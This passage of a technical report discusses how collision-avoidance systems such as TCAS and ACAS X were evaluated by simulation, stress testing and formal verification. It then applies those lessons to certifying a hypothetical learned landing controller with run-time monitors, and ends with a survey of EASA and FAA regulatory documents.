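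The risk ratios differ partly because 60% to 75% of aircraft in the US encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in Europe. TCAS estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed from rounded altitude reports, so it performs better when that aircraft is flying level. In the US model, its risk ratio against aircraft without TCAS was 10.8% when the other aircraft flew level and 16.1% when it did not.

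The encounter rates differ because US traffic was denser and included more aircraft flying by visual rules. American pilots on instrument flight plans can also take responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft by sight in good weather, which European rules did not allow. Few airliners encounter other aircraft at even the average US rate, since the high-altitude airspace where they cruise accounted for about half the recorded flight hours but only 1% of the encounters.

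The direction of a small change in risk can depend on the encounter model. With a US model from the 1990s, the reversal change raised the risk ratio against aircraft without TCAS from 9.3% to 9.8%, while version 7.1 lowered it slightly with the newer model. Some of that difference may come from the new instruction, which only the later study included.

### The European evaluation of ACAS Xa

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, evaluated ACAS Xa to help EASA decide whether to allow it in Europe. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 on simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The encounter model is based on over 12 million flight hours of radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016.

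Simulating thirty billion hours is manageable because the simulator skips the time between encounters. At the older European rate of one encounter every 432 hours, thirty billion hours would contain about 70 million encounters. At 70 seconds each, that is 1.4 million hours of simulated flight.

There are 2,500 times as many simulated hours as recorded ones, but the extra hours contain no new facts about how aircraft behave. If pilots make some unusual manoeuvre once in 100 million flight hours, there is only an 11% chance that the radar data include it. The model can combine recorded behaviour in new ways, but unrecorded combinations are only as realistic as the model's assumptions. Dean and colleagues list several limits, including the lack of encounters with more than two aircraft and of encounters in which neither aircraft is under air traffic control.

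ACAS Xa did better overall:

- It reduced the risk by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories.
- It reduced the risk by about 47% when one pilot did not.
- It issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) summarises an earlier US evaluation that found reductions of 17% to 54% on three sets of encounters, the largest of which had 75 million.

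EUROCONTROL also reported areas where ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was more effective when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and both crews responded. ACAS Xa issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters in the radar data, compared with 97% for TCAS. Where ACAS Xa issued none, the aircraft were always converging very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories. ACAS Xa also caused more height changes of over 300 feet, which could bring an aircraft closer to others. EUROCONTROL missed its target of 95% confidence for some results because it lacked computing resources. It still recommended accepting ACAS Xa, with monitoring in service to catch risks that the encounters did not include.

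### From simulation results to approval

The simulated results reach regulators through standards committees, run by RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. According to Katz and colleagues, the design team regularly presents its safety and alerting figures to committee members, including regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. Other organisations often run their own evaluations. The committees then publish a standard that contains the decision logic itself, as computer code for ACAS X, and regulators approve equipment that implements it.

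Flight tests played a smaller part than simulation, as they do for automatic landings. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters to check its simulation tools, get pilots' opinions and find faults. These flights were too few to measure the collision risk, and the crews kept a safe distance throughout. The system then flew in normal operations across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and its tracking of other aircraft.

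RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. EASA's *Introduction of ACAS Xa for operations in the single European sky* proposed the rule change needed to use it in Europe.

### Adaptive stress testing

A risk ratio does not show how the remaining near collisions happen, and random simulation rarely produces them when both pilots respond. Lee and colleagues therefore developed adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision. The learning algorithm controls the simulated environment, while the collision-avoidance system stays fixed.

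The search starts from a given encounter and can influence the random events in it, in this case the pilots' manoeuvres when they have no advisory. It scores each simulated encounter roughly as

score = R (if a near collision occurs) − d (if none occurs) + Σ log p

R is a fixed reward, d is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and p is the probability density of the random events at each time step. The d term steers the search towards closer passes before it has found a near collision. The last term favours likely events, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Without it, the search would mostly return implausible cases, such as a pilot who dives at the other aircraft.

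The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of partial encounters and runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, while still trying others. It controls events by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the simulator or the collision-avoidance system.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near collision in 18. With three aircraft, they found one in 25 of 100. Some of the causes were:

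- The aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so an aircraft told to climb began its climb from below the other.
- One aircraft turned sharply while the other descended fast, which left too little time.
- A pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory and then complied.
- Three aircraft exchanged conflicting coordination messages, and all three received the same instruction.

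The developers already knew about the conflicting messages and were working on a fix for both TCAS and ACAS X. Most of the other cases were very unlikely in real flight. The search chose the worst manoeuvres it could find and started from encounters that were likely to go wrong, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

A second version of the method runs two systems on the same encounters and looks for cases in which only one fails. Among 2,700 starting situations, it found 10 that led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and a search for the reverse found 22. These results agree with the risk ratios, but they also showed the ACAS X team where the new system was weaker, for example when an aircraft turned while climbing very fast.

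### What a search that finds nothing shows

The method found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches. Lee and colleagues say that, in each of these, either no near collision could have developed from the starting point or the search missed it.

The rule of three assumes runs drawn at random, so it does not apply to this search, which chooses each run based on earlier ones. If the first 200 runs suggest that a left turn brings the aircraft closer, most of the remaining 1,800 may explore left turns. A failure that needs a right turn could then remain hidden, and nobody can calculate the probability of that from the runs alone.

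A developer can apply the rule of three to random simulation runs, but these runs easily miss rare failures. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions in the encounters where the search found some.

A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same search has found faults that engineers planted in the system. If it finds 19 of 20 planted faults, a reviewer has some evidence of how well it detects faults like those. But it can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so their simulations could not have produced a near collision caused by a wrong altitude reading.

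The problem would be harder for the invented landing controller. An encounter in these experiments had at most 50 time steps, while a landing has about 2,250, each with its own gust and possible fault. If a search found no crash, the developer would have reason to be more confident but could not turn that result into a number for the safety case.

### Sensor errors and pilots who do not respond

Stroeve tested a common shortcut for handling altimeter error in these studies. Evaluators usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters and then adjust the result. At 12,000 feet, the typical error of each aircraft's altimeter is about 54 feet, which makes the combined error of two altimeters about 76 feet. If two aircraft miss by 250 feet vertically in the simulation, the chance that the real miss was under 100 feet is therefore about 2.5%, and the evaluator counts the encounter as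 2.5% of a near collision.

The adjustment assumes that the error only shifts the final distance, but the collision-avoidance system receives the wrong altitude and may issue a different advisory. In one of Stroeve's examples, the same two aircraft flew the same paths twice with different sensor errors, and only one crew responded to TCAS. In one run, TCAS advised that crew to level off and climb, and the aircraft missed by 1,380 feet. In the other, it advised a faster descent, and they missed by 53 feet.

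To measure the effect, Stroeve ran sets of 50,000 artificial encounters through simulation 20 times each, varying the sensor errors. For encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed, the conventional estimate of near collisions was about 5% to 8% too low for TCAS and 9% to 39% too low for a development version of ACAS Xa. For aircraft in straight flight, near collisions were too rare to compare.

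Because the bias differs between the systems, it also distorts the comparison. In encounters with changes in vertical speed but no turns, ACAS Xa had 19% fewer near collisions than TCAS by the conventional method, but only 11% fewer when the sensors varied in the simulation. If the same biases applied to EUROCONTROL's figures, the lower benefit of 16% would shrink to about 8%, and the 47% benefit with a non-responding pilot would remain above 40%. These adjusted figures are only illustrative, because Stroeve's encounters all took place at one altitude and did not follow real traffic patterns. He draws no final conclusion about which system is better.

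One explanation he suggests is that the engineers tuned ACAS Xa on results from the conventional method, which could have favoured costs that looked good partly because of the method's error. This would be a mild form of the problem that learned controllers have with simulator errors, in a system whose table anyone can inspect.

Pilots made the largest difference. Stroeve describes the usual formula for a fleet in which crews respond with probability R, which averages two simulated cases:

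P = R × P(both crews respond) + (1 − R) × P(one crew ignores it)

With the US risk ratios for version 7.1 and R = 90%, this gives 2.4%. But if each crew independently ignores advisories 10% of the time, both will ignore them in 1% of encounters, where the system cannot prevent a collision. Including that case raises the risk ratio to 4.0%, a far larger change than the update from version 7.0 to 7.1 produced.

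Real response rates may be lower. Stroeve cites an analysis of 80,955 US encounters near large airports in which crews responded to 62% of "climb" and "descend" advisories. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 20%. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because many crews ignore an advisory after they have seen the other aircraft and are keeping clear of it. The response rate is still much less certain than the differences the evaluations were designed to measure.

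The better method costs little. On an eight-core computer, 50,000 runs took 10 to 20 minutes, so 20 repetitions took a few hours.

### Relative and absolute claims

Regulators compared ACAS Xa with TCAS, which was already in service, rather than with a fixed limit on the collision rate. The developer of the hypothetical cargo aircraft has to show that the aircraft loses control in at most one of 500 million landings, regardless of how other systems perform.

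TCAS would have difficulty meeting an absolute target of that kind. In the US model, about 0.8 near collisions remain per million flight hours when both aircraft are equipped and both crews respond. If up to a tenth of these are collisions, the collision rate could be as high as 80 per billion flight hours, while the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion. This estimate is too high for airliners, which meet far less conflicting traffic than the average aircraft. Katz and colleagues put the actual rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours.

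In this model, even the collisions that TCAS causes might exceed the limit. It causes about 0.16 near collisions per million flight hours, which could mean up to 16 collisions per billion. Regulators can accept this because TCAS prevents about 300 near collisions for each one it causes. The same justification doesn't apply to a landing controller, because most of the crashes it caused would not otherwise have happened.

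Relative claims are also easier to test. With TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft, about one in 20,000 encounters in the US model still ends in a near collision, so engineers can count thousands of failures. The cargo aircraft's limit is 25,000 times lower, and its developer hopes to see no failures.

The developer could make a relative claim, for example that the learned controller crashes no more often than a conventional automatic landing system in the same simulated landings. An error in the simulated wind might then affect both systems and partly cancel out. But many errors will not cancel, because training can exploit a simulator error, such as an elevator without lag, that hardly affects a hand-written control law. Stroeve's results show that even two systems that do the same job can respond differently to the same simplification. A regulator would still want to know how often the conventional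 system crashes in the conditions the comparison covers.

### A last safety layer and a controller that is always active

Before TCAS is needed, airspace design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart, and air traffic controllers or the pilots themselves deal with most of the rest. If TCAS stopped working without anyone noticing, the near-collision rate in the US model would rise from 0.8 to 51 per million flight hours. That is a serious loss of safety, but the great majority of flights would still land without incident. By contrast, if the learned landing controller stopped working at 50 feet, the aircraft would probably crash.

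Engineers who test TCAS can also skip the hours between encounters, but they have to simulate every moment of a landing.

The physics is also simpler than in the landing simulator. An encounter simulator models two aircraft as points moving through the air while their pilots climb at a modest rate, and engineers can predict that motion well. The landing simulator has to predict ground effect, gusts, engine response and perhaps the flow over a stalling wing.

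The approval is also narrow in scope. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS performed as intended and see the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

### Measured traffic and rare faults

The encounter models are credible because radar records so much ordinary traffic. To validate their model, Espindle and colleagues compared it with 10,702 aircraft tracks from real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory. Below 18,000 feet, between 60% and 70% of those aircraft were flying level, similar to the share in the model.

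There is hardly any comparable record of the faults that matter to the cargo aircraft. If an engine fails during landing once in 100,000 flight hours, 24 million hours would contain about 240 cases. If an engine failure and strong gusts coincide in one landing in 10 million, the same hours would contain about one case, assuming two-hour flights. The developer would have to build most of the scenario model from engineering judgement. A new type of aircraft would also start with no flight hours of its own.

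Collision-avoidance systems also produce evidence after approval. Each time TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts the details, and ground stations record them. Monitoring of this kind between 2001 and 2005 revealed the pilots who responded in the wrong direction and further cases of the reversal problem. The aircraft usually miss each other in such events, so engineers can study many of them before a collision occurs. The cargo aircraft could send back a similar record of every landing in which the controller came close to a limit. The developer would have to define "close" beforehand, because a learned controller may fly smoothly until the landing in which it fails.

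## Proofs and run-time monitors as evidence beside simulation

A simulated landing shows what the learned controller does in one set of conditions. It supports a claim about nearby conditions only if the controller behaves similarly there, and a neural network may not. Formal proofs and run-time monitors cover conditions without sampling them. A formal proof gives a result that holds for every input in a region. A run-time monitor is a simple, conventionally assured function that watches the learned controller in flight and takes over when a limit is near, whatever the cause. Both still need simulation, because a proof about flight depends on a model of the aircraft and a monitor can miss a danger.

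### How a solver proves a property

Engineers state the property in a standard form: for every input in a region X, the network's output stays in a safe set S. For the invented cargo aircraft, X might contain every input with the aircraft below 100 feet and banked less than five degrees, and S might contain every aileron command under ten degrees. A program called a solver searches X for an input that breaks the property. It either shows that no such input exists or returns one for the engineers to examine.

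Much of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit's sum changes sign, the network is a linear function, and a standard method finds its largest output quickly. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

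Suppose a network with only two units computes an elevator command u, in degrees, from a pitch error e scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

u = ReLU(2e + 1) − ReLU(e)

The requirement is that u never exceeds 2.5. Over the whole range of e, the first unit outputs between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so u cannot exceed 3. That bound is too loose to prove the requirement, so the solver splits the range of e at zero. For negative e, the second unit outputs zero and the first at most 1, so u is at most 1. For positive e, both units are on and u = e + 1, which is at most 2. The requirement therefore holds for every value of e in the range.

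Modern solvers work on the same principle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that bounds each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. With well-chosen lines, it would prove the small example without splitting the region. Where the bounds are still too loose, the tool divides the region and tries again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

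### The ten properties of neural ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises left and right turns. Its lookup table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, too much for most certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both speeds. The network scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

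Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that 1.5 million simulated encounters could not rule out faults in such networks, and built a solver to check the networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear problems. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them during the search. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

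| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. Similar encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
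| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice throughout a given region | 1 each | Proved for all |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The two properties were false for different reasons. The team decided that the networks' behaviour under property 2 was acceptable because they tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property. Property 8 revealed a real disagreement with the table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining. A retrained network needs new proofs as well as new simulated landings, and some proofs are slow. Property 6 took 50 hours for one network.

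Reluplex also checked the regions around five chosen input points. Around three of them, the network's advice stayed the same when each input value shifted by up to 0.1 on the network's own scale. Around the other two, the advice could change with shifts of up to 0.05, but not with shifts of up to 0.025. Simulating only the five points would not have revealed this difference.

Rounding weakens such proofs slightly. The solver in the Reluplex study used ordinary computer arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge does not guarantee a correct result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many solvers also reason about exact real numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Under earlier competition rules, which allowed a small tolerance, a proof and a counterexample for the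 same property could in principle both count as correct. A developer can guard against the network's rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 2.4 degrees instead of 2.5, and checking that rounding on the flight computer changes the command by less than the difference.

### Safety nets

Checking ten properties leaves most of a network's advice unchecked. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) study a more thorough approach, which other researchers introduced for ACAS Xu in 2021. They compare a network with the original table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system looks in this small table of known errors first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. This combination, called a safety net, agrees with the original table at every grid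 point however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger table of errors.

The team tested two simplified open-source systems:

| System | Grid points | Share the networks got right | Combined size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (left and right turns) | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical (climbs and descents) | 36 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

In the vertical system, the table of errors takes up 99% of the memory. Both systems still fit on current avionics, unlike the original tables.

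The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point, and the study does not bound the effect of that rounding. The 2021 study checked whole boxes of states instead of points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 in the horizontal system, so Christensen and colleagues do not offer their sizes as estimates for a certified product.

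Without such a table, the developer of a landing controller could not build a safety net in this form. They could round the controller's ten inputs to a grid and check a safety limit at every point. With 20 levels per input, the grid would have about 10¹³ points, and 1,000 processors each checking a million points a second would finish in about three hours. But 20 altitude levels between the ground and 500 feet are about 25 feet apart, which is far too coarse for a touchdown. With 100 levels per input, the same check would take about 3,000 years.

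### Proving that the aircraft stays safe

All these results concern single outputs of a network. A proof that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder comes from the left does not show that the turn is early enough, or that the next advisory will not reverse it. To show that the aircraft stay apart, a solver has to analyze the network and aircraft together, as a closed loop, through the whole encounter.

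Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, one second at a time, to find which earlier states would lead there if the aircraft followed the advice of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state before running the network. If the search reached a state outside the system's 60,760-foot range, an encounter that began normally could end in a near collision.

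The search found such encounters within about a minute, and replays without the rounding confirmed them. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder approaching from behind, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, probably because the measured angle had jumped from −180 to +180 degrees.

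Random simulation rarely found these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters spread evenly over the operating range. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch produced 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches produced none. In 150 million such encounters, simulation found no near collision with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second (203 knots), but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

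The method also proved that, at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots), the version with rounded inputs was safe against every intruder that met the assumptions. The proof took 32 minutes. It covers a narrow range of speeds, checks for a collision only once a second, and assumes that aircraft turn at exactly the advised rate. That assumption is reasonable for two aircraft miles apart, but a model of landing would need to include ground effect, gusts and engine lag. A closed-loop proof can therefore replace the sampling of scenarios (premise 2) and the counting of runs (premise 3) within the region it covers, but it does not support premise 4, that the model predicts the real aircraft.

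### How large a system solvers can handle

Size is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a neural network on its own. The benchmarks in the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues organise include image-recognition networks with over 100 million parameters, although the property to be proved is usually modest, for example that small changes to one picture do not change the answer. The organisers still call neural-network verification an open problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a tool whose method handles larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which would return the developer to counting samples.

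Closed loops are much harder to verify. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, say that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and aircraft-like motion of real autonomous systems. Their own method improves on earlier ones, and their aeroplane benchmark has 12 state variables and a controller with layers of 100, 100 and 20 units. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a six-variable model of an aircraft's attitude. A landing controller could easily be as small as these networks, but its proof would also have to include the wind, the engines and the sensor faults, each of which adds variables.

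The number of steps adds to the difficulty. Solvers typically enclose all the states the aircraft could reach in a slightly larger set, then compute the next step from that set, so the excess can build up. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which studies an aircraft taxiing system, found that existing tools struggle with controllers that update at high frequency. The cargo aircraft's landing has about 2,250 steps. If the enclosure grew by a net 0.5% at each step, it would reach about 75,000 times its original size and be too large to prove anything.

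A controller may be safe even when a proof fails, because the enclosure may be too loose. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and presents a method for repairing controllers that the solver cannot certify. The controllers assign one command to each cell of a grid of states. The method searches for safer commands and changes only the cells it needs to, which avoids the main problem with retraining. The paper demonstrates this only on three small simulated tasks, such as steering a car in two dimensions.

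For now, the developer of the landing controller could probably prove limits on single commands, such as the aileron limit, and perhaps stability in calm air with a simplified model. Simulation would still have to cover complete landings in gusts.

### The run-time monitor step by step

A monitor does not require the developer to understand the network at all. Engineers know the arrangement as the Simplex architecture. On the cargo aircraft it could work as follows, 50 times a second:

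1. The sensors measure the aircraft's state, and the learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command could take the aircraft in the next few seconds, allowing for gusts. It then checks that the backup controller could still recover from any of those states.
3. If the backup could recover, the switch passes the learned controller's command to the control surfaces. Otherwise it passes the backup's.
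4. The backup controller, a hand-written control law, levels the wings, applies full thrust and climbs away for another attempt.

The switch stays with the backup until the climb is complete, an arrangement that Hobbs and colleagues, in their analysis of a neural wingman, call latched. They also describe monitors that hand control back as soon as the danger has passed, and monitors that filter, altering the command as little as possible. A filtering monitor solves a small problem at each step:

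choose u to minimise ‖u − u_learned‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u is the command the aircraft receives, and h is the remaining safety margin, for example the spare distance to the lead aircraft after allowing for the closing speed. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large but does not let it fall below zero.

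The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose the cargo aircraft descends at v = 11 feet per second, its engines take t = 1.5 seconds to respond, and it can then accelerate upwards at a = 4 feet per second squared. The height it loses before it starts to climb is

vt + v²/2a = 16.5 + 15.1 ≈ 32 feet

Below 32 feet, the backup cannot climb away before the wheels touch, so it needs a hand-written landing law. There would be little reason to use the learned controller if that law could land the aircraft in every condition. But if it could not, the monitor would have no working backup to switch to in the conditions where the learned controller is most useful, such as with a damaged wing.

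### How the monitor shifts the burden

Suppose the monitor and backup together fail to deal with one unsafe state in 10,000. The aircraft is then lost only if the learned controller creates an unsafe state and the protection fails too. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The learned controller is therefore allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours instead of once in a billion. For the cargo aircraft, the limit rises from two failures in a billion landings to two in 100,000.

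By the rule of three, the developer then needs 150,000 clean landings instead of 1.5 billion, plus about 30,000 unsafe states from which the monitor and backup recover every time. (For 95% confidence in both limits at once, the figures are about 184,000 and 37,000.) At 45 seconds each, 150,000 landings take 78 days on one test rig running in real time, so the developer could use the actual flight computer and actuators.

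The monitor also tightens the bound from real flights. The 500 matching test landings bound the mismatch probability at 0.6%, and multiplying that by one in 10,000 gives an upper bound of six in 10 million on the real failure probability. This bound is 300 times the limit, compared with 3 million times without the monitor.

The one-in-10,000 figure needs its own evidence, but a good learned controller rarely produces unsafe states to test the monitor with. The developer could use early versions of the network, saved during training, because they crash often. But their mistakes may be cruder than those of the finished network and easier for the monitor to catch. Starting landings from bad positions has the same weakness. The monitor, switch and backup become the most critical parts of the system, so they need the strictest assurance level. Engineers can meet that level with the usual methods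 because they wrote this code against requirements.

### When the controller and the monitor fail together

The multiplication is only valid if the two failures have no common cause. Let λ be the rate at which the learned controller creates unsafe states, q the chance that the monitor or backup fails for unrelated reasons, and β the share of unsafe states whose cause also defeats the protection. The accident rate is then

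λ × [(1 − β)q + β]

With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and q = 10⁻⁴, a share β of only 1% gives about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. To preserve most of the benefit, β has to be well below one in 10,000. Nobody will ever have enough failures to measure a share that small, so the developer has to argue for it from the design.

Sensors are the most obvious common cause of failure. If rain makes the height sensor read 30 feet too high, a monitor that uses the same sensor gets the same wrong height as the learned controller. It calculates that there is still room to recover and does not act until the aircraft is two feet above the runway. Hobbs and colleagues intend their monitor to be completely independent of the neural controller, but both need the aircraft's position. A second height sensor that works on a different principle would help more than a second copy of the same one.

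The monitor and the network can also share a model error. If the engines really take three seconds to respond, the cargo aircraft loses 48 feet before it climbs, and a monitor designed for 32 feet will always switch too late. The network, trained in a simulator with the same fast engines, will also tend to correct late. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a rigorous monitor that uses a safety certificate, a function of the state whose value must not fall below zero. The monitor proves in flight that the certificate holds throughout the region the system could reach next. This avoids proving it for every possible state, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of variables grows. The guarantee holds only if the predicted region really contains the aircraft's motion and each check finishes before the next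 measurement. The monitor also has to look ahead by the time needed for recovery plus two measurement intervals, about 4.3 seconds for the cargo aircraft.

### States with no recovery, and needless switching

Some states look safe even though failure is already unavoidable. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is going too fast to stop in time. A monitor that blocks only the last bad command acts too late, because the mistake happened several steps earlier. The monitor needs the boundary of recoverable states, which is often infeasible to calculate exactly.

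Engineers therefore place the limit early, so the monitor sometimes switches when it does not need to. Each needless climb has its own risk. If one landing in 100 ended in a needless climb, and one such climb in a million led to loss of control, these climbs would cause one loss in 100 million landings even if the learned controller were perfect. That is five times the cargo aircraft's limit.

An F-16 simulation illustrates the trade-off on a small scale. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a network to hold airspeed with the throttle and compared it with two versions that had a run-time filter. One filter limited how fast the throttle could move, and the other predicted the airspeed and chose a throttle setting to keep it within limits. The hardest test combined noisy measurements, a changed aerodynamic model and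 a sudden change of target speed, and it required the airspeed to stay within 2% of the target for the final five seconds.

| Version | Runs that met the requirement in the hardest test | Time to settle at a new speed in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 12 of 20 | 2.3 seconds |
| With throttle-rate limit | 15 of 20 | 4.7 seconds |
| With predictive filter | 19 of 20 | 6.3 seconds |

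The filters helped in bad conditions but slowed the response in good ones. One failure in 20 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of about 22%, and the simulation modelled only airspeed and engine power. The predictive filter also allowed for prediction errors only up to a limit, which they should exceed 30% of the time. That may be acceptable for holding speed, but the cargo aircraft needs a rate of one miss in 10,000.

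### Staged operation

Developers can also limit the harm from mistakes while they collect evidence. In shadow running, the learned controller receives live sensor data and computes commands, but a conventional autopilot flies the aircraft. This exposes timing faults and strange commands at almost no risk. But because the commands never move the aircraft, shadow running cannot show how errors build up in a closed loop.

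The flight test that Hobbs and colleagues planned for the neural wingman adds risk gradually. The team could begin with a simulated lead aircraft, so the wingman cannot collide with it, and bring in a real one later. The test aircraft has a safety pilot and automatic limits that turn the experiment off while the aircraft is still well inside its normal flight envelope. The cargo aircraft's developer could similarly start in light winds at remote airfields, where a crash would endanger few people, before flying to airports near towns.

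Once the aircraft is in service, the monitor's interventions provide data on how often the learned controller creates unsafe states. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would make 1.5 million landings. If the controller created an unsafe state in two landings per 100,000, the monitor would correctly intervene about 30 times a year. An actual rate ten times higher would become obvious within weeks. But if the monitor missed one in every 10,000 unsafe states, a miss would occur only about once in 330 years, so service records would provide almost no evidence of whether the monitor is as reliable as the developer assumed.

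## What aviation regulators accept from simulation

As of late 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a binding rule specific to machine learning in aircraft. The general safety requirements still apply, and the regulator decides in each project what evidence will satisfy them. A developer who relies on simulated landings therefore needs to know which documents are binding, which are proposals and which are only advisory.

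A regulator can impose requirements through general regulations. It can also impose a special condition on a particular project to cover a novel feature that the regulations do not address. Guidance describes a way to comply but is not mandatory. A proposed rule is not binding until the regulator adopts it.

EASA has published most of the relevant documents, starting in December 2021 with a concept paper on machine learning that assists a person. Four months later, it created a way to make that guidance compulsory with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition tied to the specifications for small aeroplanes. The condition requires the applicant to comply with every applicable objective in the concept paper. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

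EASA broadened the guidance with Issue 02 of the concept paper in March 2024. It published its first proposed rule on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 for comment in June 2026.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law, which reaches aircraft through EASA's rules | AI in general |
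| EASA special condition (2022) | Binding on a project once EASA applies it | Machine learning that assists a person |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (2024) | Guidance | Supervised and some unsupervised learning, under human oversight |
| NPA 2025-07 (2025) | Proposed rule; comments closed in March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, under human oversight |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (2026) | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
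| FAA circular on automatic landing | Guidance | Simulated and real landings by automatic systems |

### Simulated data in Issue 02

Issue 02 is EASA's most detailed document on test data. Because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, EASA asks for "learning assurance", in which the developer takes planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process and shows that the model performs as required on data it has not seen. The developer keeps three separate data sets: one to train the model, one to compare versions during training and one for the final test. In a safety-related application, the test set must share no data points with the other two.

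EASA ideally wants test data to come from the real world, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. The invented cargo aircraft has the opposite mix, with 500 real test landings and up to 1.5 billion simulated ones. The conditions in EASA's example are also those where engineers have the fewest measurements to validate a simulator.

EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate a slower, more detailed calculation. Their test data can come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The networks that replace the ACAS Xu tables resemble this case, because the tables define the right answer. A landing controller does not qualify, because its commands can be checked only on the real aircraft.

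### Completeness and representativeness

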